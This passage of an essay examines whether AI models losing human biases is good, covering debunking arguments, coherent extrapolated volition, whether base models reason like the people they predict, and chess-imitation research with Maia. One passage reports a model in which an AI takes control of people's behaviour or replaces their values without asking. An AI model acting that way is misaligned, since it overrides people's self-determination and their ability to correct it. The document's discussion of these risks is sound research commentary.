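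Reck and Seibold (2026) study when German workers retire. People who treat the official retirement age as a reference point may experience stopping earlier or later as a loss. In their analysis, which effects of a policy count towards welfare depends on whether this is a bias or what they call a normative preference, and they consider both possibilities. They find that small local increases in the official age improve welfare, while financial incentives to retire later have ambiguous effects.

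**Partiality to kin** is the second disputed case. Suppose a woman can rescue either her brother or two strangers, and she rescues her brother. If every life matters equally, she has made a moral mistake, though probably a forgivable one. Many philosophers would say instead that caring more about one's brother is part of having a brother, and that a woman who first had to work out whether saving the strangers would do more good would be a worse sister.

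One argument that she is mistaken comes from evolution. Relatives share genes, so natural selection would have favoured people who looked after their relatives whether or not they had any moral reason to. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain how such debunking arguments work with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. According to a debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without tracking any moral truth.

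Some of these arguments are local, meaning they apply only to certain values. Dale and Saad mention Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who think evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone. Other arguments are global and apply to all moral values.

Critics such as Guy Kahane and Selim Berker have argued that debunking discredits too much. Natural selection presumably also gave us the belief that pain is bad, since animals that don't mind injuries are less likely to survive. If concern for brothers is discredited by its evolutionary origin, concern about pain seems to be too, and then impartial benevolence has nothing to aim at. Another response is that moral truths depend on human attitudes. If so, showing that our values would have been different had history gone differently doesn't debunk them, just as it wouldn't debunk table manners. Dale and Saad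 doubt that this protects all our values, because the claim that morality depends on attitudes could also have an evolutionary explanation.

Dale and Saad mainly worry about AIs that find such arguments convincing. A model trained to accept a plausible one, such as the argument that our disregard for animals comes from tribal instincts, may generalise and drop other attitudes with tribal roots, including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. It might also notice that its own values came from developers who weren't simply tracking the truth either. A model that changed this way might score as less biased on any test that counts partiality as a bias.

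Dale and Saad recommend erring on the side of AIs that change their values too little. An AI that responds correctly to debunking arguments could still be dangerous for other reasons, while a wrong response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous. This rule is sensible when someone can correct the AI later, which Dale and Saad also want. If nobody can, an AI that keeps a mistaken value could do lasting harm too.

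**The difference between acts and omissions** divides people even when the numbers are clear. If a disease will kill 10 out of 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 out of 10,000, some parents would refuse the vaccine because they would feel responsible for a death it caused. Psychologists call this omission bias, and the name seems fair here because refusing doubles the child's chance of dying, and it makes no difference to the child whether the vaccine or the disease is the cause.

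But the same distinction helps explain why most people think a surgeon would be wrong to kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones, even if nobody found out. They would be alarmed by an AI that had reasoned its way out of that view. According to Dale and Saad, the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene has tried to debunk this view by arguing that values based on duties and prohibitions have less justification than values based on consequences. Anyone who rejects his argument needs another way to distinguish the parents' case from the surgeon's. One difference is that the vaccine lowers the risk to every child who gets it, whereas the surgeon sacrifices a man who gains nothing. A test that only measures whether a model treats harmful acts and harmful omissions alike would miss this difference.

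**Concern for an identifiable victim** leads people to give more to one named, photographed child than to a large number of children they know only as a statistic. People who consider this an error usually argue that the child in the photograph doesn't suffer more than the others, and that most donors would agree if asked. But people may be unable to care about a number at all, so the rest of their concern may come from their concern for particular people.

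The psychologists Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic taught people that donors give more to a named victim than to statistical ones, then asked them for donations. The lesson narrowed the gap, but only because people gave less to the named child. They didn't give more to the statistical victims. If a language model gives equal weight to one named victim and one anonymous victim, we can't tell from that alone whether it gives the anonymous victim more weight than people do or the named victim less.

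### Biases as sensible shortcuts

Some apparent biases may be useful shortcuts rather than errors or values. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers wrongly judge people by a standard suited to a mind with unlimited time and a world with known probabilities. A saver who divides her money equally between the available funds ignores their past returns. But if the records are short, a formula that uses them may do worse than she does, because luck will distort its estimates.

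Resource-rational analysis gives this idea a mathematical form by counting the effort that thinking takes. It can be applied to anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to the number a person started from. In an invented example, a shopper guesses a price by starting from a number that is $16 too high, and each step of thought halves her remaining error. Every dollar of error costs her 10 cents, and each step takes effort she values at 15 cents. The first step saves her 80 cents, the second 40 and the third 20. A fourth would save only 10, so she should stop after three, with a guess that is still $2 too high. Her guesses will always lean towards the starting number, even though she is making the best possible trade-off between error and effort.

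If a step of thought instead costs 1 cent, she should take seven steps and stop about 12 cents from the right price. Most of her bias has disappeared, although she cares about the same things as before. A language model that needs less compute for each step of thought than its predecessor might lose a bias in the same way.

Treating biases as optimal shortcuts doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. To call a shortcut optimal, we have to say what the person is trying to achieve, which is what we wanted to find out. The shopper example works because we stipulated how bad an error would be for her. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that redefining biases as optimal would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people have roughly the goals of evolution, which they don't.

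Thorstad applies this tradition to language models. He borrows the term "bias bias" for researchers' tendency to find biases that aren't there, and he calls his attitude to many reported biases in models "optimism". His cases are anchoring in code, the influence of background knowledge on a model's reasoning about "if" statements, and a supposed overreliance on easily recalled information when a model extracts drug interactions from text. Optimism can be reasonable in the case of background knowledge, because a logic test may require the model to ignore what it knows about the world, but someone who asks a practical question usually wants it to use that knowledge.

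Thorstad accepts that models really are inconsistent about the two disease programmes. This is part of his position, which he calls anti-Panglossian meliorism after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who thought that we live in the best of all possible worlds. It is hard to think of a limit on time or information that would justify the inconsistency, since both descriptions are short and a simple subtraction shows that they describe the same outcomes.

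### Coherent extrapolated volition

If we can't say in advance which human habits are errors, perhaps people could decide after more thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he wants the diamond he thinks is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A.

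Under this proposal, an AI that lost human biases would be doing part of what people want. Loss aversion or partiality to kin would survive only if people would still endorse it after learning everything relevant. Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments may change which preferences a person keeps after reflection.

The diamond is an easy case because the man's goal stays the same while his belief changes. It is less clear what happens when someone corrects an inconsistency between preferences. Infante and colleagues discuss how this happened to Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, when he first saw two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

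| | Option | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| | Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice | Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| | Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. No assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1 and $2,500,000 a utility of x. Preferring Gamble 1 means that 1 is greater than 0.1x + 0.89, so x is less than 1.1, but preferring Gamble 4 means that 0.1x is greater than 0.11, so x is more than 1.1.

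Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets and saw that only eleven of the tickets made any difference to either choice. If one of those eleven was drawn, both choices were between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

He could also have become consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how he reflected, but see no reason to think it led to the only correct answer. If the gambles had been written out differently, he might have reached the other answer. In that case his reflection didn't uncover a preference he had all along, and may have created a new one.

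Savage was an expert with a theory to defend, but ordinary people seem to be open to the same influence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people heard an argument for one of the answers to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds about which was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. If so, an AI that tried to work out what a person would want after hearing certain facts and arguments might reach different answers depending on the order in which it presented them.

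Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by having the AI act only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Dale and Saad suggest a similar rule for AIs that face debunking arguments, in which a parliament of AIs with different outlooks can act only when most or all of them vote for it. Requiring agreement protects people from an arbitrary result, as long as doing nothing is safe, but it protects them less from a correction that would change everyone in the same direction. If all the extrapolated people stopped caring more about their own children than about other people's, they would agree, but many parents today would still regard the result as a loss.

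Those parents might also object to an AI that changed them without asking. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, an AI that knows what people want, and knows that they are bad at getting it, does better by taking control of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the model can't yet represent self-determination, so it can't count losing it as a harm. People's approval afterwards wouldn't show that the change was acceptable, since someone whose values the AI had replaced would probably approve too. Asking beforehand is better, but people may not know what they are agreeing to. Savage would gladly have agreed in advance to make his choices consistent, but he couldn't have known which of them he would be giving up.

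## Whether predicting biased text requires biased reasoning

To judge what a model lost when a bias disappeared, it helps to know whether the model ever had the bias. A base model that writes a human mistake may reason as the people in its training text do, or it may only predict what they tend to write, as an experienced teacher predicts which wrong answers a class will give.

### What the training rewards

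A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Many people asked for the ball's price say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who answer this puzzle in the training text write 10 cents and 40 percent write 5 cents.

Developers score a base model's predictions by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to whatever came next. A model that gave it a probability of 1 loses nothing. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. (The unit is the nat.) If the model gives "10 cents" a probability of q and "5 cents" the rest, its expected loss is

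L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6, the curve's lowest point. The same calculation works for any other frequency, and a similar one works for more than two answers. So the best possible predictor gives each answer, including wrong ones, a probability equal to how often people write it.

| Predictor | Probability on 10 cents | Probability on 5 cents | Expected loss (nats) |
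| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the writers | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Nearly certain of the right answer | 1% | 99% | 2.77 |
| Nearly certain of the wrong answer | 99% | 1% | 1.85 |

A predictor that solves the puzzle and predicts that people will give the correct answer does worst. One that falls for the puzzle and assumes everyone else will too also does badly. Training rewards knowing how often people get the puzzle wrong, which is different from either solving it or falling for it.

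It also rewards predicting which writers will give which answer. Suppose half the documents are quick replies, in which 90 percent of writers say 10 cents, and half are careful explanations, in which 30 percent do. The overall share is still 60 percent, but a model that can tell the two kinds of document apart can lower its expected loss from 0.67 to 0.47.

The loss depends only on the model's probabilities, not on how the model arrives at them. A model could have memorised the 60 and the 40, or it could solve the puzzle and then adjust for human error, or it could run through something like the human mistake, and the loss would be the same as long as the probabilities were. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023) makes the general distinction between cognition and its outputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains it by comparison with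 evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a student doing her algebra homework isn't thinking about either. In the same way, training for prediction can produce a system whose inner workings look nothing like the question "what word comes next?"

### Yudkowsky's case that models are predictors

People sometimes argue that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it, since it only copies them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that copying is the wrong description of the task. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.)

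He starts with text that is easier to write than to predict, such as a web page where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write the line "8633, 89, 97", someone only has to choose two primes and multiply them. To predict what follows 8633, a model has to find its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers with hundreds of digits.

Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A scientist writing up an experiment reports what happened, but a model that has read only the first half of her paper has to work out what probably happened. An author can spend days on a passage, while GPT-4 has perhaps 200 consecutive steps of computation to predict each piece of it, by Yudkowsky's rough estimate. He also imagines someone who makes up nonsense words on the spot. Anything she says counts as human speech, but a system would need to know an extraordinary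 amount about her to assign a 20 percent probability to the word she says next.

He then argues that people make errors without effort, but an observer has to know a person well to predict which error she will make. If the observer then plays her on stage, he will make her errors deliberately, and nobody should conclude that the observer is as error-prone as she is.

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that these models' task is harder than being a human. Because the task is both different and harder, he would be surprised if the models came to think as humans do to perform it.

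His examples refute the idea of a ceiling at human ability, since log loss keeps falling as a predictor improves, even after it becomes as clever as the people who wrote the text. They don't show whether real models get far beyond that point. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, doubts that the difficulty of predicting text perfectly matters much for real models. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But winning a third of the games isn't impressive, because a program can do that by choosing at random.

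The second conclusion is the one that matters for biases, and it has much less support. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complains that the paper argues only about the task developers train the models on, though its title is about what the models are. That seems right. If a matching predictor and a biased crowd can both produce 60 and 40, then the difficulty of producing 60 and 40 for everyone on the internet doesn't show what happens inside a model that does it fairly well.

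### The actress and the drunks

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, addresses this gap with a thought experiment about an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a certain bar will say. She has to know them all as individuals rather than learn to play a typical drunk, just as a language model has to predict particular words by particular people.

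Nobody would expect her to become drunk by learning this. Now suppose someone repeatedly adjusts her brain and keeps only the changes that improve her predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this still wouldn't make her drunk, because drunkenness would make her thinking sloppy. She might forget whether she was predicting drunk Alice or drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, and whoever was adjusting her brain would undo the change.

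Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that people predict others partly by feeling what they feel. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a friend may let himself become a little angry and notice what he wants to do. They answer that this works because he and Alice have the same kind of brain, so he can use his as a template for hers. A language model starts its training with nothing like a human brain. They also point out that good reasoning about a complicated event seldom consists of acting it out, since the reasoner usually has to consider several possible outcomes at once.

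The argument works well for drunkenness, which interferes with nearly everything a person does, but biases are usually much narrower. Someone who blurts out "10 cents" can still keep Alice and Carol apart, and a model with the same weakness might predict most text well. The pressure on a model to reason without bias is therefore much weaker than the pressure on the actress to stay sober. The actress was also sober before she went to the bar and can be sober again when she goes home. A base model has no such earlier state, because it learned everything it can do by predicting people, and it isn't obvious that this training must produce a clear-headed reasoner separate from the people it imitates.

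The reply about templates is also less decisive than it looks. A model has no template for a human mind when training begins, but once it has learned to predict a few million people, it can use whatever helps it predict one of them as a template for the next.

If the comparison holds, a base model that writes "10 cents" never had the bias, just as the actress was never drunk, and a successor that answers correctly may only be playing a different part. Lost biases would then be much less alarming. But kindness in a model's text would also be a part, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. They imagine a developer training a model only on kind things people have said, and think the model's beautiful sentiments would be no more real than a speech in a play. Someone who explains a model's errors as acting can't easily treat its human-sounding values as its own.

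### Simulators

The pseudonymous writer janus gave another account, which doesn't involve an actress, in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, early writers on AI safety expected powerful AIs to be agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, or oracles that answer questions. *Simulators* argued that base models such as GPT-3 are none of these. When a user asked one a question, it might give a stupid answer or start telling a story, because it was continuing a text and the text didn't have to contain a good answer.

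Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, which determine how a storm or a chess match will unfold but have no goals. A base model contains something like the laws of text. Given the opening of a document, it produces a probable next word, adds that word to the document and repeats the process. The resulting text can include characters with beliefs and aims, such as Darth Vader in one continuation and a shy student in the next, but the model is not any of these characters.

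On this account, the question of whether the model neglects base rates makes sense only once someone specifies which character is speaking, because the mistake belongs to the character and not to the model. Yudkowsky ends his essay by denying that GPTs are simulators, but much of his disagreement with janus comes from their describing different things. He describes the network that assigns the probabilities, while janus mostly describes what happens when someone uses those probabilities to write text one word at a time. They do disagree about whether there is a performer behind the characters. The supplement describes a performer who is unlike the people she plays, whereas janus thinks there may be no performer.

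Fine-tuning complicates both accounts. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model such as ChatGPT is still a simulator, now restricted to playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. That is plausible for a model that has learned mainly from raters' opinions of how it responds. It is less convincing for a reasoning model, because long practice on checkable problems could easily produce methods that no character in the original text used. The reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thinks that, for this sort of reason, questions about a model trained purely on human text already had little practical importance by 2024, though they were still useful practice for harder questions.

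### Why a model might share the human shortcut

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, posted a critical reply to Yudkowsky's essay in April 2023, both on the Alignment Forum and under the essay's EA Forum copy. He agrees that prediction can require more than human ability, but rejects the inference that a mind must be strange because the task it performs is difficult.

Human brains, he says, also spend much of their effort predicting sensory input. Without limits on time and memory, that task is as hard as predicting the internet, because what reaches a person's senses can depend on anything in the observable universe. One of his friends, for example, had to predict the results of vast numbers of particle collisions while working on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. If a task of unlimited difficulty doesn't make human thinking inhuman, it needn't make a model's thinking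 inhuman either. He adds that we can learn little about what a system will do from what a loss function would reward. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, for instance, and fail despite the enormous reward for success.

Kulveit thinks we should look at how brains and language models allocate limited computation. He divides a person's errors into random ones, which are hardly worth trying to predict, and systematic ones. He thinks the simplest way to predict the systematic ones is often to reproduce the process that caused them. He doesn't claim that this always happens. Depending on its design and limits, a system might think as a human would or predict human answers in a very inhuman way.

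The bat-and-ball puzzle shows how this could work. A model that sees the puzzle often can memorise both answers, so this example uses new items and prices. A racket and a shuttlecock cost $2.20 together, and the racket costs $2 more than the shuttlecock. The tempting answer for the shuttlecock's price is 20 cents, which is $2.20 minus $2. The right answer is half of that, 10 cents. A model has to subtract and then halve to get the right answer, but it only has to subtract to get the tempting one.

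Suppose that 60 percent of people again give the tempting answer, and that a model which can't calculate one of the two answers has to spread its remaining probability evenly over 20 prices. A model that has learned only the tempting calculation then has an expected loss of 1.87, compared with 2.47 for a model that has learned only the correct one and 0.67 for a model that has learned both. If a model has room for only one calculation, it will predict people's answers better by learning the mistaken one, which is also simpler.

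In a larger model, training should add the missing step. The model can then produce either answer and must predict which one the writer would give. It reaches the mistaken answer by stopping partway through the reasoning that leads to the correct one, so it would be misleading to call it an unbiased reasoner imitating a biased one. Not every bias has this structure, and in some cases the mistaken and correct methods may have nothing in common. But the example shows that a model can partly reason like us and partly only predict us.

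Training also puts little pressure on a limited model to develop a separate reasoner just for puzzles, because log loss counts all text equally. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person notices the question about Kenya, but predicting "capital" after "the" improves the model's score just as much as answering it. Correct solutions to tricky problems make up very little of what the model has to predict. But a general ability to reason helps predict many other texts, and a model that has it can apply it to puzzles with few extra resources.

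A model may need less computation to predict something like itself, because it can reuse its own methods. *implications of predicting the next token*, a post from May 2026, argues that as language models write more of the internet's text, newer models gain more from using themselves as a guide to how that text continues. A commenter there suggests that if another agent plans in nearly the way you do, you could use your own planning to predict it instead of building a second model. If the same holds for predicting people, a model would gain more from reusing its own methods the more human-like they are, and a model whose reasoning has moved away from ours would have to do extra work to predict us.

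### What evidence from inside a model would show

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that models are predictors and expects them to think very differently from people. But he says the loss function leaves open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. In the second case, the model would copy the steps a person would write down and reach a good answer for the same reason the person does.

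He suggests asking the model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. If the second request gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He thinks each method is better in some respects, because the model has a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. Human steps would be almost useless to a sufficiently powerful predictor, but he expects AI to transform the world well before predictors become that powerful.

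The comparison helps show where a model's competence comes from, but not whether a wrong answer is a pretence. To find that out, researchers would have to examine the model's computation, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Suppose a model has just written that the shuttlecock costs 20 cents. Researchers could train a small program to search the model's internal activity for the right answer, 10 cents. Failing to find it would be some evidence against the idea that the model computed the right answer and wrote the wrong one to imitate human error. But finding it wouldn't settle the question, because a network can hold information that has no effect on what it writes.

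They would therefore have to interfere with the model as well. If they removed the correct answer from its internal activity and the mistaken answer changed too, the mistake probably depended on the solution. If the mistake survived, the shortcut could run without the solution. They could also find whatever produces "20 cents" when the model is writing as a careless character, disable it, and then ask the model the question with no character specified. If its ordinary mistakes also disappeared, the model was using the same shortcut for itself and for others.

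That second result would matter for lost biases. If a model uses the same shortcut in both roles, then training that removes the bias from its own answers should also make it worse at predicting biased people. If the two are separate, its predictions of other people should survive. A decline in those predictions wouldn't prove that the shortcut was shared, though, because the assistant's character may leak into every other part the model plays. (Some models do make the people they simulate too accurate.)

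A recent interpretability study gives indirect evidence on this question. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reports that a team at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. To do this, Claude has to compare the length of the current line with the document's usual line length. The team found that Claude represents such quantities as positions along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares or combines them by rotating the curves, which is not how a typist would describe her own method.

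This supports Yudkowsky to the extent that training for prediction can produce very odd machinery. But odd machinery at this level is compatible with human-like reasoning at a higher one. The same post mentions research suggesting that the brain cells that track a person's location use a code with the mathematical shape of a many-dimensional doughnut, and people aren't aware of it. People also have no well-known systematic bias in judging the length of a line, so the study doesn't show whether any errors Claude makes come from a human shortcut. It does suggest that asking Claude where its errors come from would be of little use, because Claude couldn't have described the spirals in conversation.

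### Prompts that imply an expert

A model's answer depends on what the prompt implies about the writer. Janus describes a user who got a poor answer from a base model, then a much better one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model was at first completing a text in which someone asks a question, rather than trying to answer it, and that many such texts contain poor answers.

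*implications of predicting the next token* compares this to GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a random street view and must work out its location. A sign reading "Welcome to Poland" would greatly help a player looking at a nondescript forest. A player of AI Dungeon, a storytelling game that ran on GPT-3, found that he could escape from any situation by calling for the chopper, and a Vietnam-era helicopter would arrive. The phrase worked like the sign. It indicated that the text was probably a war story, where helicopters come when people call them.

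The effect follows from Bayes' law, and the two kinds of document from the bat-and-ball example are enough to show it. Half are quick replies, in which 10 percent of writers get the right answer, and half are careful explanations, in which 70 percent do. With no further information, a matching predictor gives the right answer a probability of 40 percent. Now suppose the prompt introduces the writer as a mathematics teacher, and that such introductions are nine times as common in the careful documents. The probability that this document is a careful one rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the probability of the right answer becomes

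0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.64

The model has no more information about bats and balls than before, yet most of its answers are now correct. Someone who tested it only with the first prompt would call it biased, while someone who used only the second would probably say it had mostly overcome the bias.

A prompt can also elicit better reasoning without mentioning an expert. Tom Shlomi, another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, notes that texts often state an outcome before they describe how it came about. A prompt that begins by saying that something succeeded can therefore draw out better steps than the average writer would have taken. But if a model has learned only to subtract, no prompt will get the right price of the shuttlecock from it, except by luck.

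### Choosing one answer from many

A base model produces probabilities, and developers have to choose how to turn them into an answer. One way is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a model that gives "10 cents" a probability of 60 percent writes it 60 percent of the time. Another is to always take the most likely answer. Developers can also choose something in between with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1.

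Whether a low temperature removes human error depends on whether people make the same error. Imagine two problems that 40 percent of people get right. In the first, the other 60 percent make different slips, and each of six wrong answers gets 10 percent. The second is the bat and the ball, where all 60 percent give the same wrong answer. The chance that a matching predictor gives the right answer is then as follows:

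| | Drawing in proportion (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | Always the likeliest answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered errors | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One shared error | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Where the errors are scattered, taking the likeliest answer works like a vote, and the model does better than most of the people it learned from. This is one way that a chess model can outplay the people in its training data. Where people share an error, the same procedure turns a common mistake into a universal one. Biases are shared errors by definition, so a low temperature will tend to exaggerate any bias that most writers have and hide any that only a minority have. (A model that writes word by word takes the likeliest word at each step, which doesn't always produce the likeliest answer overall, but the tendency is the same.)

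Always taking a model's likeliest answer can greatly exaggerate the loss of a bias. Suppose an older model puts 51 percent on "10 cents" and its successor puts 49 percent, with the rest on "5 cents" in both cases. A researcher who uses this method will find that the older model makes the mistake every time and the newer one never does, although their probabilities differ by only two percentage points. She would see how close they are if she recorded the probabilities or drew a few hundred answers from each model at a temperature of 1.

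## Evidence from chess and reading, where human error is measurable

Invented percentages can only show how a predictor might copy human mistakes or drop them. Chess is a good place to find out what real networks do. Computers have played better than any person for about twenty years, so a program can score every human move. The website Lichess has records of more than a billion games. Each player there has a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The average is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above her opponent wins roughly three games in four.

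Chess also avoids most of the difficulty about goals that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Nearly everyone who plays wants to win, so giving away a queen for nothing is a mistake unless the player is losing on purpose. This makes errors easy to count, but it also means chess can't test values. A network that stops making human blunders gets better at what nearly all players already wanted to do, and none of the experiments below includes a choice like refusing the one-dollar offer.

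### Predicting the moves of weak players

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether chess programs could predict the moves of people at a given level. They built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. They excluded opening moves, which many people memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

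Developers usually make a strong chess program beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. Versions of Stockfish limited this way matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves. The strongest version was the best at predicting almost any player, including a poor one, so the weaker versions didn't resemble weaker people. Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46 percent, but each version predicted players of different levels about equally well.

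The researchers then trained networks of Leela's type on human games, using 12 million games for each rating band. At their best, these networks, called Maia, predicted 51 to 53 percent of players' moves, and each was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. No model could get near 100 percent, because the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, defined as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Looking ahead makes a program play better, but it made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

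Human chess mistakes have a pattern that weakening a strong program doesn't reproduce. A weakened Stockfish and a weak human player may win equally often but make mistakes in different positions. Similarly, a model whose average score on bias tests matches people's may still make different mistakes, and making an unbiased model worse at reasoning probably wouldn't give it human biases.

### Later versions of Maia

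The nine original networks learned separately, so they could predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and still better players would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings along with the position. It matched 53.25 percent of human moves on average across levels, compared with 51.39 percent for the best single Maia. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 27 percent of positions, compared with about 1 percent for the original networks.

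*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent of human moves on a different set of positions, where Maia-2 matched 52.0 percent. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not built for chess, matched 53.7 percent. It had an advantage over Maia-2 because it received the earlier moves of each game, but a network trained mostly on ordinary text had still learned a good deal about how people play.

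Monroe and colleagues also trained the same network design on Leela's games instead of human ones. This made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and it later beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The design could therefore imitate people well or play excellently, depending on what it learned to predict.

A chess program can also be both humanlike and strong. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program that learned only from human games and adjusts how much it looks ahead. Against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its playing strength differed from theirs by only 49 points on average, and it played grandmasters at about their own level. Looking ahead made the first Maia worse at imitating people, but in Monroe and colleagues' comparison it slightly improved Allie's predictions of human moves, from 55.7 to 55.9 percent.

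### Errors that depend on the clock

Maia's developers removed moves made in time trouble from the training games, so the networks learned nothing about it. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, included these moves and trained two nearly identical networks. One received the players' remaining time, the type of game and the pace of recent moves, and the other didn't. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 56.2 and 55.5 percent.

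The difference was much clearer when players had less than 5 percent of their time left. People blundered in 11.6 percent of these positions, the network given the clock time in 11.4 percent, and the network without it in 9.5 percent. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the boards the same but changed the first network's clock information to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 percent.

The network that couldn't see the clock learned an average of hurried and unhurried play, so it played too accurately when people had little time left and slightly too badly when they had plenty. Its excess accuracy came from not knowing how much time was left, not from being too good at chess to imitate people. Some language models that make simulated people too accurate may have a similar problem, because a prompt that asks for an ordinary person's answer rarely mentions that the people in the original study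 were tired, distracted or in a hurry to leave.

### What a network knows while it imitates a beginner

When Maia-2 predicts a beginner's blunder, it might fail to represent the threat the beginner missed, or it might represent the threat and predict the blunder anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined the network's internal representations to determine which happens. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder for low-rated players and the best move for high-rated ones.

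First they trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a certain piece is under threat, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 percent accurate, almost regardless of the rating the network was imitating. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Maia-2 processes the board before it takes the rating into account, and it would be surprising if such basic facts then disappeared. Tang and colleagues had found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of who is winning was easier to read from the network when it was imitating stronger players. That evaluation is harder because it depends on looking ahead, whereas the 172 facts are all visible on the current board.

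Jiao and colleagues then intervened. In one experiment they amplified the internal features most closely associated with a relevant fact. In another they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move, and left everything else alone. They trained a separate last layer for each of 71 facts and tested it on new positions. For imitated players rated below 1200, the results were as follows:

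| Change to the network | How often it chose the best move |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.4% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% |
| Relevant features amplified | 42.7% |
| Last layer retrained on activity from the highest rating only | 80.0% |
| Last layer retrained on activity from all ratings | 82.8% |

The 80 percent figure is the most informative because the last layer had never received the activity the network produces when it imitates weak players, yet it could usually find the best move in that activity. This suggests the network is more like the actress who stays sober while she predicts what drunks will do than like a beginner who doesn't know the best move.

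The network may have had the necessary information without putting it together, just as a model that subtracts but doesn't halve has part of the solution to the shuttlecock puzzle. So the evidence doesn't show that it worked out the best move and then suppressed it. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 gets right when it imitates strong players, so their results don't apply to mistakes it makes at every rating. They don't claim that language models imitate people in the same way.

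### Playing better than the people in the training data

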